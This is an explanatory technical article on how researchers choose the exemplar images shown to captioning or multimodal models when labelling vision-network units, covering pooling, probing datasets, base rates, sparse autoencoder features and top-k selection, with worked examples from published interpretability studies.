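# Choosing the images used to describe vision neurons in words

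## From a unit's activations to the images a describer sees

Automated neuron labelling produces a short description of what one component of a neural network responds to. For vision models, researchers usually run a large collection of images through the network, pick out some that activate the component, and give those to a captioning model or a multimodal language model (one that takes images as well as text). The model returns a phrase such as "dog noses" or "human hands". People then rely on this phrase as the component's description when they search, audit or edit the network.

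Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind, called MILAN, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, and used its labels to edit an image classifier. They trained the classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with a random and usually wrong name. Using MILAN's labels, they identified 300 text-related components among the 1,024 they examined. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading pictures from 58.8% to 63.7%. An edit like this needs labels that are roughly right, and Hernandez and colleagues call their descriptions partial and potentially noisy because each one is based on a small fixed number of images.

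Older methods did not depend on a handful of pictures, but they could only choose labels from a list. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compared a component's activity with pixel-by-pixel human annotations and assigned the best-matching annotated concept. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the annotations with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. It used CLIP to compare a component's activity across a whole image collection with each entry in a vocabulary, by default the 20,000 most common English words. Free description needs no set vocabulary, but somebody has to decide which images the describing model gets.

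### Units and their activations

A vision network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one per position, which researchers call an activation map or a channel. *Summit* (2019), a system for visualising what image classifiers have learned, gives the example of an edge-detecting filter, whose map has larger values where the input image has an edge.

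Researchers who label units often write "neuron" when they mean a whole channel, as Oikarinen and Weng do, and as Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) do in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. "Unit" is safer because it covers a single neuron, a convolutional channel, and the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, which come up below.

Ranking images by how much they activate a channel requires a single number per image, but a channel produces a grid of activations for each image. Pooling reduces this grid to one number, which is the unit's activation on that image. Oikarinen and Weng write pooling as a summary function $g$ applied to the activation map. They use the mean over positions but note that any function returning one number would work. Bai and colleagues also use the mean, while *Summit* uses the maximum.

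Ranking images by a channel's maximum activation can give a different order from ranking them by its mean. Suppose the channel has a 7 by 7 map, with 49 positions. On one image, a single position reaches 9.8 and the other 48 are at zero, so the maximum is 9.8 and the mean is 0.2. On another image, every position is at 2, so the maximum and the mean are both 2. The first image ranks higher by maximum but lower by mean.

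Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, describe the maximum as a measure of peak feature strength and the mean as a measure of how much of the feature the image contains. They warn that a small but strongly activating patch can distort the maximum. The mean can be the same for one strong response as for many weak ones, so they suggest adding the standard deviation. Neither the maximum nor the mean is correct in general, but two studies that pool differently may describe the same unit from different images.

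Some units need no pooling. A vision transformer, the other common type of network, divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each patch, often with an extra vector (the CLS token) that summarises the whole image. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) uses only this summary vector or its equivalent, so each unit already gives one number per image.

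### Ranking, selection and the exemplar set

The collection of images that a researcher runs through the network is the probing dataset. It needs no labels. Oikarinen and Weng point out that any public dataset will serve, or a combination of several, or unlabelled pictures from the internet. Nor does it have to be the data on which the network was trained. Once every image has an activation, sorting the dataset from highest to lowest is trivial, and the whole procedure becomes

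$$\text{label} = \text{describer}(\text{selection}(\text{ranked probing dataset})).$$

Images have to be selected because the describer can't take in the whole ranking. Meissen and colleagues note that current multimodal models work well with only a limited number of images per query, and studies typically show them between a few and a few dozen.

The images that come out of the selection step form the exemplar set. Hernandez and colleagues give the formal definition from which later work starts. Let $f_i(x)$ be the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, and $\eta_i$ a threshold for that unit. Then

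$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\},$$

that is, all inputs on which the unit's activation exceeds the threshold. For convolutional units, $X$ is the space of all image patches the size of the unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect its output at one position. A patch of that size yields a single value, so the definition needs no pooling.

Because nobody can enumerate every possible patch, MILAN replaces $X$ with a dataset and keeps only the 15 images that activate each unit most, each with a mask marking the regions where the unit was active. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) uses almost the same formula, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, and also fills the set with the top-ranked images from a probing dataset.

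For one unit, a threshold and a fixed count are equivalent, because a threshold just under the $k$th-highest activation returns exactly $k$ images, ties aside. Across many units, the two rules can give different results. A common threshold of 5 might return thousands of images for one unit and none for another whose activations never get that high, so $\eta_i$ is set separately for each unit $i$. A threshold has no upper limit, so $E_i$ always includes the strongest images. A rule that draws only from the middle of the ranking, or that mixes in weak images, also produces an exemplar set in the ordinary sense of "the images shown", although no single threshold defines it.

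The describer can be a person, a model, or several models in a row. To train MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write one sentence about the highlighted regions in each exemplar set, with three people for each of about 20,000 units. A captioning model learned from those sentences. For a new unit, MILAN searches for the description $d$ that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E_i) - \log p(d),$$

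where the first term is high if people would be likely to write $d$ about these images, and the subtraction penalises phrases that people would write about almost any unit. (The working version gives the subtracted term a smaller weight, because at full weight the output reads badly.) Bai and colleagues train nothing. They have BLIP, an off-the-shelf captioning model, caption each image separately and then have GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise what the captions share. Hoang and colleagues shrink the images, tile them into one picture and ask GPT-4V for the common concept.

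These describers differ a good deal in what they can put into words, but all of them get their evidence about the unit from the selection step. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that an image can activate a unit strongly without being representative of what the unit does.

### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoder features

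Representative images are hardest to choose when a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, mention neurons that activate strongly for both cellphones and rulers. Hernandez and colleagues found a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's label for it left out the cupcakes. Hoang and colleagues found that GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when the images had no single identifiable concept in common, so they kept only a subset of images that resemble one another before prompting. This helps the describer name something, but it also ensures that there will be only one thing to name.

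The converse problem is that a concept may not be represented by any single neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) gives both problems as reasons why methods that label individual neurons struggle. One common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store concepts as combinations of neurons, so a single neuron takes part in many of them.

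A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small additional network, trained on the activations of a model that stays fixed. In the version that Pach and colleagues set out, it takes a layer's activation vector $v$ and computes a list of feature activations

$$\varphi(v) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v - b)),$$

then tries to rebuild the original vector from that list, $\hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\varphi(v) + b$. In the simplest design $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and training minimises

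$$\lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \varphi(v) \rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second penalizes having many features active at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) explain in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* that this penalty forces the SAE to compress the information and encourages distinct, interpretable features. Each entry of $\varphi(v)$ is one SAE feature with an activation on every image, so a researcher can rank a probing dataset by that activation and label the feature exactly as they would a neuron.

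Recent studies label SAE features largely because each one is more likely than a neuron is to have a single subject. Pach and colleagues measured this with a score that averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit. In the final layer of a CLIP model, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best feature of an SAE with the same number of units scored 0.57 or 0.82, depending on the SAE's design, and about 90% of features in the higher-scoring design scored above the original neurons. People also judged which of two sets of images was more uniform, and their choice matched the score in 82.8% of cases.

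But the gap probably overstates the difference in what a describer would see. An ordinary neuron has some intermediate value on nearly every image, so the weighted average includes nearly every pair in the dataset, and the score is low even if the neuron's few strongest images look alike. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so those images drop out of the average.

The zero activations of SAE features are also useful for selecting images. Meissen and colleagues train SAEs with 512 features for several of their models and let about 20 be active per image, so the average feature is active on about 4% of images. They can therefore count an image as positive for a feature if the activation is above zero and negative if it isn't. Many ordinary neurons have no such boundary, so the researcher has to pick one.

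### Three choices and an invented unit

With the unit, the pooling and the describer settled, three choices determine what the describer sees. One is the probing dataset, since no selection rule can show an image that the dataset lacks. Another is the activation range: only the strongest images, or a sample from a wider band. The last is whether to add contrast images, weakly activating ones that show what the unit does not respond to, and where to get them. Meissen and colleagues single out the activation range and the contrast images as the two parts of sample selection. The difficulty they describe is that strongly activating images tend to share several attributes at once, only one of which may be driving the unit. (They also vary the number of images and their layout in the query.)

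To compare the choices, suppose a researcher runs the 10,000 images in dataset A through a network and records the following activations for one unit. All the figures are invented.

| Images in dataset A | Number | Share of dataset | Activation | Position in the ranking |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Zebras | 60 | 0.6% | 8 to 10 | 1–60 |
| Striped fabrics | 240 | 2.4% | 4 to 7 | 61–300 |
| Fences and blinds | 700 | 7% | 1 to 3 | 301–1,000 |
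| Horses on grass | 200 | 2% | near 0 | among 1,001–10,000 |
| Everything else | 8,800 | 88% | near 0 | among 1,001–10,000 |

The three groups with activations clearly above zero all contain parallel stripes, so this unit isn't polysemantic in the way that a dog-and-cupcake unit is. A good label would mention stripes and ideally add that zebras produce the strongest response. Zebras are also the rarest group in the table, and their images show a particular body shape and often a grassy background. The horse images share both features but barely activate the unit.

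## Choosing the probing dataset

The describer sees only images from the probing dataset. If the dataset has no zebras, the label won't mention them, even if a zebra would strongly activate the unit.

Suppose the researcher with the invented stripe unit replaces the 60 zebra images in dataset A with 60 pictures of empty rooms, which barely activate the unit, and calls the result dataset B. On dataset A, the 20 images that activate the unit most strongly are all zebras. On dataset B, the 240 images of striped fabric rank highest and fill the top 20, so a describer would probably answer "striped fabric" or "textile patterns". The unit and the selection rule are the same in both cases. Each label accurately describes its 20 images but leaves out most of what activates the unit.

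One clue is the unit's maximum activation, which is about 10 on dataset A but only about 7 on dataset B. Someone with only dataset B can't tell that 7 is low, but they could also run a sample of the model's training images and see whether the activation goes much higher.

Methods that choose from a word list can sometimes get round this limit. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label the output units of a classifier trained on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. In one test they probed the classifier with CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures that includes no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It correctly named two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. This can work because CLIP can score "little blue heron" higher for some pictures than for others even when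 none of them shows a heron, and those scores may still track the unit's activations. Oikarinen and Weng think captioning methods are unlikely to do this, since people don't write captions about things that aren't in the picture.

### Base rates and the top of the ranking

Having a few zebras in the dataset isn't always enough, because the share of images that contain a thing (its base rate) also affects which images rank highest.

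If one kind of image activates a unit more strongly than every other kind, it fills all of the top $k$ places whenever the dataset has at least $k$ images of it, which is a base rate of at least $k/N$ in a dataset of $N$ images. For the top 20 of 10,000 images, this threshold is 0.2%, and zebras make up 0.6% of dataset A. If dataset A had only 8 zebra images, the top 20 would be 8 zebras and 12 striped fabrics. The describer would then be much more likely to answer "stripes", but only because the dataset happened to contain so few zebras.

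Adding more images of the same sort doesn't help by itself. A version of dataset A with a million images in the same proportions would have 6,000 zebras, and the top 20 would be the most extreme of these. They may well be more alike (all close-ups, for instance) than the top 20 from the smaller dataset.

When a unit responds about equally to two things, each appears among the top-ranked images in proportion to how common it is in the dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, report how often objects appear in ADE20k, a collection of scenes such as rooms and streets, and Pascal, a collection made for object recognition. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Chairs appear in 13.5% of Pascal images and 16.7% of ADE20k images.

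Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to dogs and to chairs, leaving aside pictures that contain both. Its top 20 pictures from Pascal would have about 9 dogs and 11 chairs on average, and a describer might well mention both. Its top 20 from ADE20k would usually have one dog or none, because chair pictures outnumber the roughly 100 dog pictures in that dataset by more than 30 to 1.

Bai and colleagues may have run into this with real data. They labelled a network trained on aerial photographs of farmland and sorted the labels for one of its layers into six types of land cover. No labels fell under water and wetlands or under shrubland. They hypothesize that the first category was empty because water and wetlands made up only about 0.275% of the images, and the second because labels for shrubland overlapped with those for cultivated land. It's also possible that the layer has no water units,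 but we can't tell from this dataset.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how base rates and dataset size limit what a researcher can establish about a unit. They treat labelling as a search for the concept whose presence best matches the unit's activations, and they ask how far the match on a particular dataset can be from the match on the whole population that the dataset samples. One measure of the match is AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect match is 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the AUROC on dataset $D$ is within

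$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,|D|}}$$

of the true value, where $|D|$ is the number of images and $\rho$ is the concept's base rate.

With $\delta = 0.05$, the figures for dogs give a margin of 0.04 on Pascal's 10,103 images and 0.14 on ADE20k's 19,733. The smaller dataset is about three times more precise for dogs because it has far more of them. A method that searches a whole vocabulary divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates so that the margin holds for all of them at once. For 20,000 words, this roughly doubles the margin.

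Other measures are less affected. When Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that occurs in one image per thousand, precision (the share of strongly activating images that contain the concept) had much smaller errors than AUROC. These results are about methods that score a fixed list of concepts. A captioner computes no such score, but anyone who tests its caption on held-out images will face the same margins of error.

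### One network labelled with two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how much the probing dataset matters. They used a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, trained to classify photographs into the 365 kinds of scene in the Places365 dataset. They labelled units in its second-to-last layer with Network Dissection, once using ADE20k and once using Pascal. Both are parts of Broden, the annotated collection that Network Dissection normally uses.

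Network Dissection scores how well a unit matches a concept by intersection over union (IoU). It marks a position as active if the unit's activation there is in the top 0.5% of that unit's activations across the dataset. It then divides the area that is both active and inside the annotators' outlines of the concept by the area that is active, inside the outlines, or both. It labels the unit with the highest-scoring concept only if that score is above 0.04.

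On both datasets, 123 units passed this threshold. Some received the same label twice, or nearly so, and others received labels with no obvious connection:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 172 | car | 0.055 | bus | 0.101 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
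| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV monitor | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues report in the main text that 60 of the 123 units have very different labels, but their appendix, which lists all 123, gives the number as 69. They don't explain the difference. The count depends on a judgement of which pairs are very different, and the appendix's 69 include car and bus (neuron 172) and sea and boat. Both counts are about half of the units.

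They found the same thing when they explained the network's predictions instead of its units. For the hockey-arena class, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Base rates are one likely cause, but the two datasets also show the same places differently. ADE20k's bedroom pictures usually show the whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible.

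Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units are not the reason for the label changes. If neuron 239 were polysemantic, it would respond to both pool tables and horses, and each dataset would bring out one of the two. To check this, they scored each of the 69 units for the other dataset's label too, and only 7 passed the 0.04 threshold for both concepts.

IoU scores are a weak test of that, though, for two reasons.

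First, the two datasets sometimes label the same objects with different words. In 18 of the 69 cases the Pascal label was bus, airplane or train, and all 18 scored exactly 0.0 on ADE20k, where the corresponding labels are autobus, plane and railroad train. These zeros are therefore no evidence about how the units respond to buses, airplanes or trains.

The second reason is that a rare concept can't pass the threshold at all. The active area is always 0.5% of the dataset. If a concept covers a smaller share $q$ of all pixels, the intersection is at most $q$ and the union is at least 0.5%, so

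$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{q}{0.5\%}.$$

To reach 0.04, a concept has to cover at least 0.02% of all pixels. Dogs appear in 0.5% of ADE20k images. If they fill 3% of each of those images on average, they cover only 0.015% of all pixels, and even a perfect dog detector would fall short of 0.04. So 7 in 69 may well be too low.

### Whether the result carries over to captions

The difference in vocabulary also makes it hard to apply the main result to captioning. Network Dissection can't return a word that a dataset's annotators never used, so a neuron's label can change because the dataset's word list changed. A captioning model has the same vocabulary whichever images it receives. It might output "vehicles" both for cars from one dataset and for buses from the other.

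Vocabulary can't explain everything, however. Neuron 257 scored 0.279 for bus on Pascal, the highest score in the list. On ADE20k its top label was tent, at 0.042, so autobus scored no higher. This could be because ADE20k has few buses, or because its buses look different or take up less of the picture. Any of these differences would also change the images a captioner has to describe.

In another experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the words the same. For each of 32 concepts annotated in both datasets, they trained one linear classifier per dataset to recognise the concept from the network's features. Each classifier corresponds to a direction in feature space. The classifiers worked reasonably well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 1 would mean they were identical. This suggests that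 the images matter even when the vocabulary doesn't change. But they don't report how similar the directions would be for two random halves of one dataset, so some of the difference could be noise in fitting the classifiers.

A like-for-like test for captions would describe the same units twice, with the same describer and selection rule, and change only the dataset. A search for a published test of this kind found none. The closest thing to it is a comparison by Oikarinen and Weng, who held the word list fixed and changed the probing images. They labelled the output units of an ImageNet classifier, for which the correct label is the name of the class:

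| Probing dataset | Exact class name, chosen from the 1,000 class names | Similarity to class name, chosen from 20,000 English words |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100 (training set) | 46.2% | 0.366 |
| Broden | 70.5% | 0.395 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 95.0% | 0.526 |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 95.4% | 0.523 |

The CIFAR-100 training set and the ImageNet validation set both have 50,000 images, so the number of images can't explain the gap between 46.2% and 95.0%. The datasets differ in both subject matter and resolution (CIFAR-100 images are only 32 by 32 pixels), and the experiment doesn't separate those two effects. Adding Broden to ImageNet made almost no difference.

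This test favours ImageNet about as much as a test could, because each unit is trained to detect one ImageNet class and the validation set has 50 pictures of every class. Hidden units have no known correct description to compare with, and many respond to colours or textures that any collection of photographs would contain. The choice of dataset probably matters less for those units.

Bai and colleagues reran their method, Describe-and-Dissect, to caption units in an ImageNet network with a second probing dataset, CIFAR-100, and got labels such as "blue-themed oceanic scenes" and "dark-themed imagery". They consider that the method still performs well, but they support this with examples and don't count how many labels changed. The method's project page, *Describe-and-Dissect*, lists five experiments that remove or replace parts of the procedure, none of which changes the probing dataset.

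### Measuring how well a dataset fits the model

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing with images that resemble the model's training data, and they suggest a way to measure the resemblance. A researcher records the class that the model predicts for each probing image, then replaces the model's last layer with a new one and trains it to copy those predictions, keeping the earlier layers fixed. The dataset's score is the accuracy with which the new layer reproduces the predictions.

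For the scene classifier, Pascal scored 63.7% and ADE20k scored 75.7%. As a check, they tried a bird classifier with test images from the same collection as its training images, and the score was 89.3%. They treat each score as an upper limit on how much of the model an explanation built from that dataset can account for.

The original last layer would reproduce every prediction, so when the retrained layer falls short, the probing images didn't contain enough information to recover it, either because they are unlike the training images or because there are too few of them. ADE20k is nearly twice the size of Pascal, so some of its lead may come from size alone.

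The test doesn't need any annotations, which makes it practical for captioning methods. A researcher with several candidate datasets could draw the same number of images from each, train on most of them and measure accuracy on the rest. It would also help to check which classes the model predicts, because a dataset of only bedrooms would be easy to copy and score close to 100%, but would be useless for studying the other 364 kinds of scene. The score also describes the dataset as a whole, so a dataset can fit the model well on average and still lack the one kind of image that a particular unit responds to.

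### What existing methods probe with

Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) point out in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* that MILAN usually uses a validation set held out from the model's training dataset. These images closely match the training data without any extra effort, and the model did not see them during training. CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect mostly use the ImageNet validation set together with Broden, even for a network trained on Places365. FALCON, which Bai and colleagues compare with their own method, supplements the images that activate a unit most strongly with similar ones that barely activate it.

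Describe-and-Dissect enlarges its dataset in another way, by cropping the regions of high activation from the images that activate a unit most and adding the crops as new images. It then ranks the whole collection again. Crops can remove background that would mislead the captioner. In an example on the project page, adding the crops removes irrelevant associations from one unit's candidate labels.

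Crops alone don't work well either. For one early unit, Bai and colleagues found that the crops showed only blue, while the whole pictures showed that the blue belonged to underwater scenes. For a later unit, the crops were so small that the captions were wrong, and only the whole pictures showed that the subject was dogs. They therefore keep both the crops and the whole pictures.

Combining datasets can produce labels that describe things the model never encounters in use. This seems to have happened when Bai and colleagues labelled the units of a satellite-image classifier using satellite images, ImageNet and Broden together. In one layer, 41.65% of the units were labelled "fishing", but deleting all of them did not change accuracy for any of the ten types of land. Most likely, these units hardly respond to satellite images, so ordinary photographs filled the top of their rankings.

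The dataset also affects comparisons between methods. Bai and colleagues asked people to rate labels from four methods against the 10 images with the highest mean activation for each unit. They took these images from their own probing dataset, and they acknowledge that ranking by maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better. The choice of images therefore partly explains why MILAN averaged 3.21 out of 5 on the ImageNet network while Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15.

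### Small changes to the images

Even a dataset with the right contents can give unstable labels. Srivastava and colleagues added random noise to the probing images and labelled the same units again. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05, on pixel values between 0 and 1. They compared MILAN's labels before and after adding noise, using a text-similarity score that is 1 for identical phrases, and counted a label as changed if the score was 0.642 or lower.

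In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average similarity was 0.886 with the weakest noise and 0.742 with the strongest. In an early layer it fell less, from 0.936 to 0.843. Individual units varied widely around these averages, so some labels barely changed while others became quite different. Srivastava and colleagues report that noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 was enough to change the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers.

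Noise can change a label by altering the unit's activations, and therefore the image ranking, or by altering the images given to the describer. These figures combine the two effects. They also come from MILAN's captioning model, which is older and much smaller than the multimodal models researchers now use. A stronger describer might describe noisy images more accurately, but it would still receive different exemplars if the ranking had changed.

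Deliberate changes to the probing images do far more damage. Srivastava and colleagues could change the labels of more than 80% of units by altering fewer than 10% of the images. They consider an auditor who relies on probing images from the model's developer. Such an auditor would do better to collect the images independently.

Yan and colleagues measure how much a unit's label varies with the sample of images. They draw 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling images with replacement, label the unit with each, and keep the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A unit that needs only one label is stable. With a captioner, the researcher would also have to generate 100 captions per unit and decide which differently worded captions mean the same thing. The procedure can't reveal content missing from the original dataset, such as zebras in dataset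 B, because it only resamples images that are already there.

### Criteria for a choice

The model's validation set is a good default, because it matches the training data and usually contains what the model learned to recognise. If it isn't available, the retrained-layer test can help choose a substitute.

A close match is not enough to find behaviour that nobody expected. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chest X-ray model with a unit that seems to detect cloudy lungs but really responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If every cloudy lung in the probing dataset came from that hospital, no selection of images could separate the two. The researcher needs X-rays from other hospitals, and unmarked ones from the same hospital. It helps to list in advance what a unit might respond to, and then check that the dataset has examples of each possibility without the others.

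A dataset's size matters mainly because it affects how many images of each relevant kind the dataset contains. If a subject appears in 0.1% of images, a dataset needs 20,000 images to contain an expected 20 of that subject, and more if some must be held out to test the label. For rare subjects, adding pictures of them is much easier than enlarging the whole dataset. This changes the base rates, so researchers should record what they add.

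The pictures should also be at least as detailed as the images the model normally receives. The poor results with CIFAR-100 are consistent with this but don't prove it. Low resolution could weaken the unit's response to fine detail and make the pictures harder to describe. The kind of image can also affect which selection rule works best, so a rule that suits photographs may not suit medical scans.

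Finally, it is worth labelling at least a sample of units with two datasets, in separate runs. If the researcher merged datasets A and B, the top 20 images would again all be zebras from dataset A. Separate runs give "zebras" and "striped fabric", which together are likely to make a reader think of stripes. Where the two labels have nothing obvious in common, as with pool tables and horses, the researcher should look at more of the unit's images before relying on either label.

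## Showing only the strongest activations

Once the dataset is fixed, the simplest selection rule is top-k selection, which shows the describer the $k$ images that activate the unit most. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run every image through the model and pool the unit's activations into one number per image.
2. Sort the images from the highest number to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and skip any image that is nearly the same as one already kept. One way to test this is to compare the two images' embeddings (the vectors that a model such as CLIP computes for them) and skip the second image if they are too close.
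4. Stop after keeping $k$ images.
5. Pass these images to the describer, with a mask or heatmap if the unit has an activation map.

Steps 3 and 4 have to run together, because taking the top 20 images first and then removing 12 near-copies leaves only 8.

The table gives the settings for MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, and for Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues.

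| Setting | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | maximum over positions | mean over positions |
| Number of images | 15 | $K$, with no value in the description of the method |
| Activation threshold | 0.99 quantile of the unit's activations | none for choosing images; a separate one per activation map for cropping |
| Near-duplicates | no step described | limit on overlap between crops |
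| What the describer gets | all 15 images with masks | one image at a time, then a summary of the captions |

The entry for MILAN's pooling comes from Bai and colleagues. They switched to the maximum when they compared their labels with MILAN's human descriptions, because MILAN's images had been ranked by the maximum.

MILAN's threshold has little effect on which images are shown. The top 1% of positions must span at least 1% of the images, so in a dataset of 50,000, at least 500 images contain a position above the threshold. The describer sees 15 of these, and the threshold mainly determines which regions the masks highlight in them.

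Describe-and-Dissect sets its cropping threshold with Otsu's method, which splits the values in an activation map into a high and a low group that differ as much as possible. It also limits how much a new crop can overlap earlier ones, measured by IoU. Bai and colleagues give this limit as 4, which must be a mistake, since IoU never exceeds 1. The limit doesn't apply to the overlap between a crop and the picture it came from, so one photograph can take up several of the $K$ places.

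### The case for the maxima

Top-$k$ selection can process all units in one pass over the dataset, storing only the $k$ highest-activating images so far for each. For 2,048 channels, 50,000 images and $k = 15$, that means about 31,000 entries, while a rule that needs the whole ranking has to store 102 million activations. Top-$k$ selection also involves no random draw, so anyone with the same model, images and pooling gets the same exemplar set.

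The labels are less reproducible than the images. When three people described the same 15 images for MILAN, their descriptions agreed only weakly. Average agreement for each network was between 0.17 and 0.27 on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity that gives identical sentences a score of 1. For one unit, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes".

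A better argument for the maxima is that strong activations may be more trustworthy than moderate ones. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, tested this with concept vectors, directions in a model's internal space that stand for known concepts such as "car". The score of a token (roughly, one patch of the image) with embedding $z$ for concept $c$ is the dot product

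$$s_c(z) = \langle z, v_c \rangle,$$

where $v_c$ is the concept vector. Human annotations show which tokens really belong to the concept.

Most of those tokens looked like background. On OpenSurfaces, a dataset of annotated materials and surfaces, only about 40% of them scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept, even in the layer with the greatest separation. But most images with the concept had at least one token above that level.

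Goldberg and colleagues therefore predicted that a concept was present whenever an image's highest-scoring token passed a threshold. They compared this rule with several alternatives, including averaging over all tokens, using the CLS token, and asking the model whether the concept was in the picture. For the vector methods, they chose the layer and threshold on separate validation data. The table shows F1 scores for concept vectors in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

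| Dataset | Highest token | Mean over tokens | CLS token | Asking the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They then varied the threshold to see how much of the range was useful. Most concepts were detected best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens passed. A lower threshold let through more of the concept's tokens, but also too much noise.

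They also offer an explanation for why the reliable signal collects at the top. Attention is the operation by which each token takes in information from the others. Suppose that part of the attention layer looks for a concept and writes the same concept back into the tokens. If $\Delta^{(l)}$ is the gap between two tokens' scores at layer $l$, then in the noiseless case

$$\Delta^{(l+1)} = (1 + \lambda\gamma\overline{V}^{(l)})\,\Delta^{(l)},$$

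where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are how strongly this part reads and writes the concept, and $\overline{V}^{(l)}$ is an attention-weighted variance of the scores. All three are positive, so every gap grows. Gaps among high scores grow fastest when the attention-weighted scores are skewed upwards. (If this went on for long enough, attention would settle on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the high scores would fade.) The theory doesn't explain where the initial skew comes from.

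I think these results are good evidence for one part of top-k labelling, the idea that if a unit tracks some concept, its strongest responses are the most likely to involve that concept. They also support using maximum rather than mean pooling, at least for transformers. But Goldberg and colleagues started from annotated concepts and tested detection rather than captions, so nobody had to work out what the concept was.

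The top 5–10% of a concept's tokens is also a much broader selection than the top 20 images. An image has many tokens and needs only one in the top 5–10% to count, so this selection can cover most images that contain the concept. The result is weaker for SAE features, where detection was about equally good whatever fraction of the tokens passed the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues think this is because SAE training already makes activations sparse.

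### How many images to show

There is no standard value of $k$. *AnyBottle* (2026), a pipeline that uses a multimodal model, has a prompt template that supplies the activations of the top 4 images and a written summary of what they show. The template can also include results from further experiments, so the final label need not depend only on those four images.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of images changes a model's judgement in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They studied whether "Rosetta neurons", whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models, were more likely than other neurons to respond to a single visual feature. They ran 50,000 synthetic images through each vision model and ranked them for each neuron by mean activation over patches. They then gave GPT-5.4 the neuron's top 20 images, each with a heatmap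 and an overlay, and had it judge whether one feature explained them all.

They repeated this with 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 images. The more images they gave GPT-5.4, the fewer neurons it judged to have a single meaning. The rates began to settle at around 20 images, so they used 20 in their main experiments. The gap between Rosetta neurons and the others stayed about the same throughout.

This makes sense because any two photographs have something in common, so a small set can make almost any unit look coherent. The result is a reason to be wary of labels based on two to five images. It isn't direct evidence that 20 images give the best label, because the test counted yes-or-no judgements and didn't score the descriptions.

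Raising $k$ also gives the describer more images while drawing the added ones from further down the ranking. Here the added images still ranked near the top, since even 50 images are only the top 0.1% of 50,000. Meissen and colleagues compared selection rules directly and measured both a gain from more images and a loss from using only extreme ones.

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.4 could predict which new images would activate a neuron after seeing the neuron's top 20. They gave it ten new images without heatmaps. Five were the next in the ranking, and five were random images from the bottom half. Its accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, and its F1 was 0.764.

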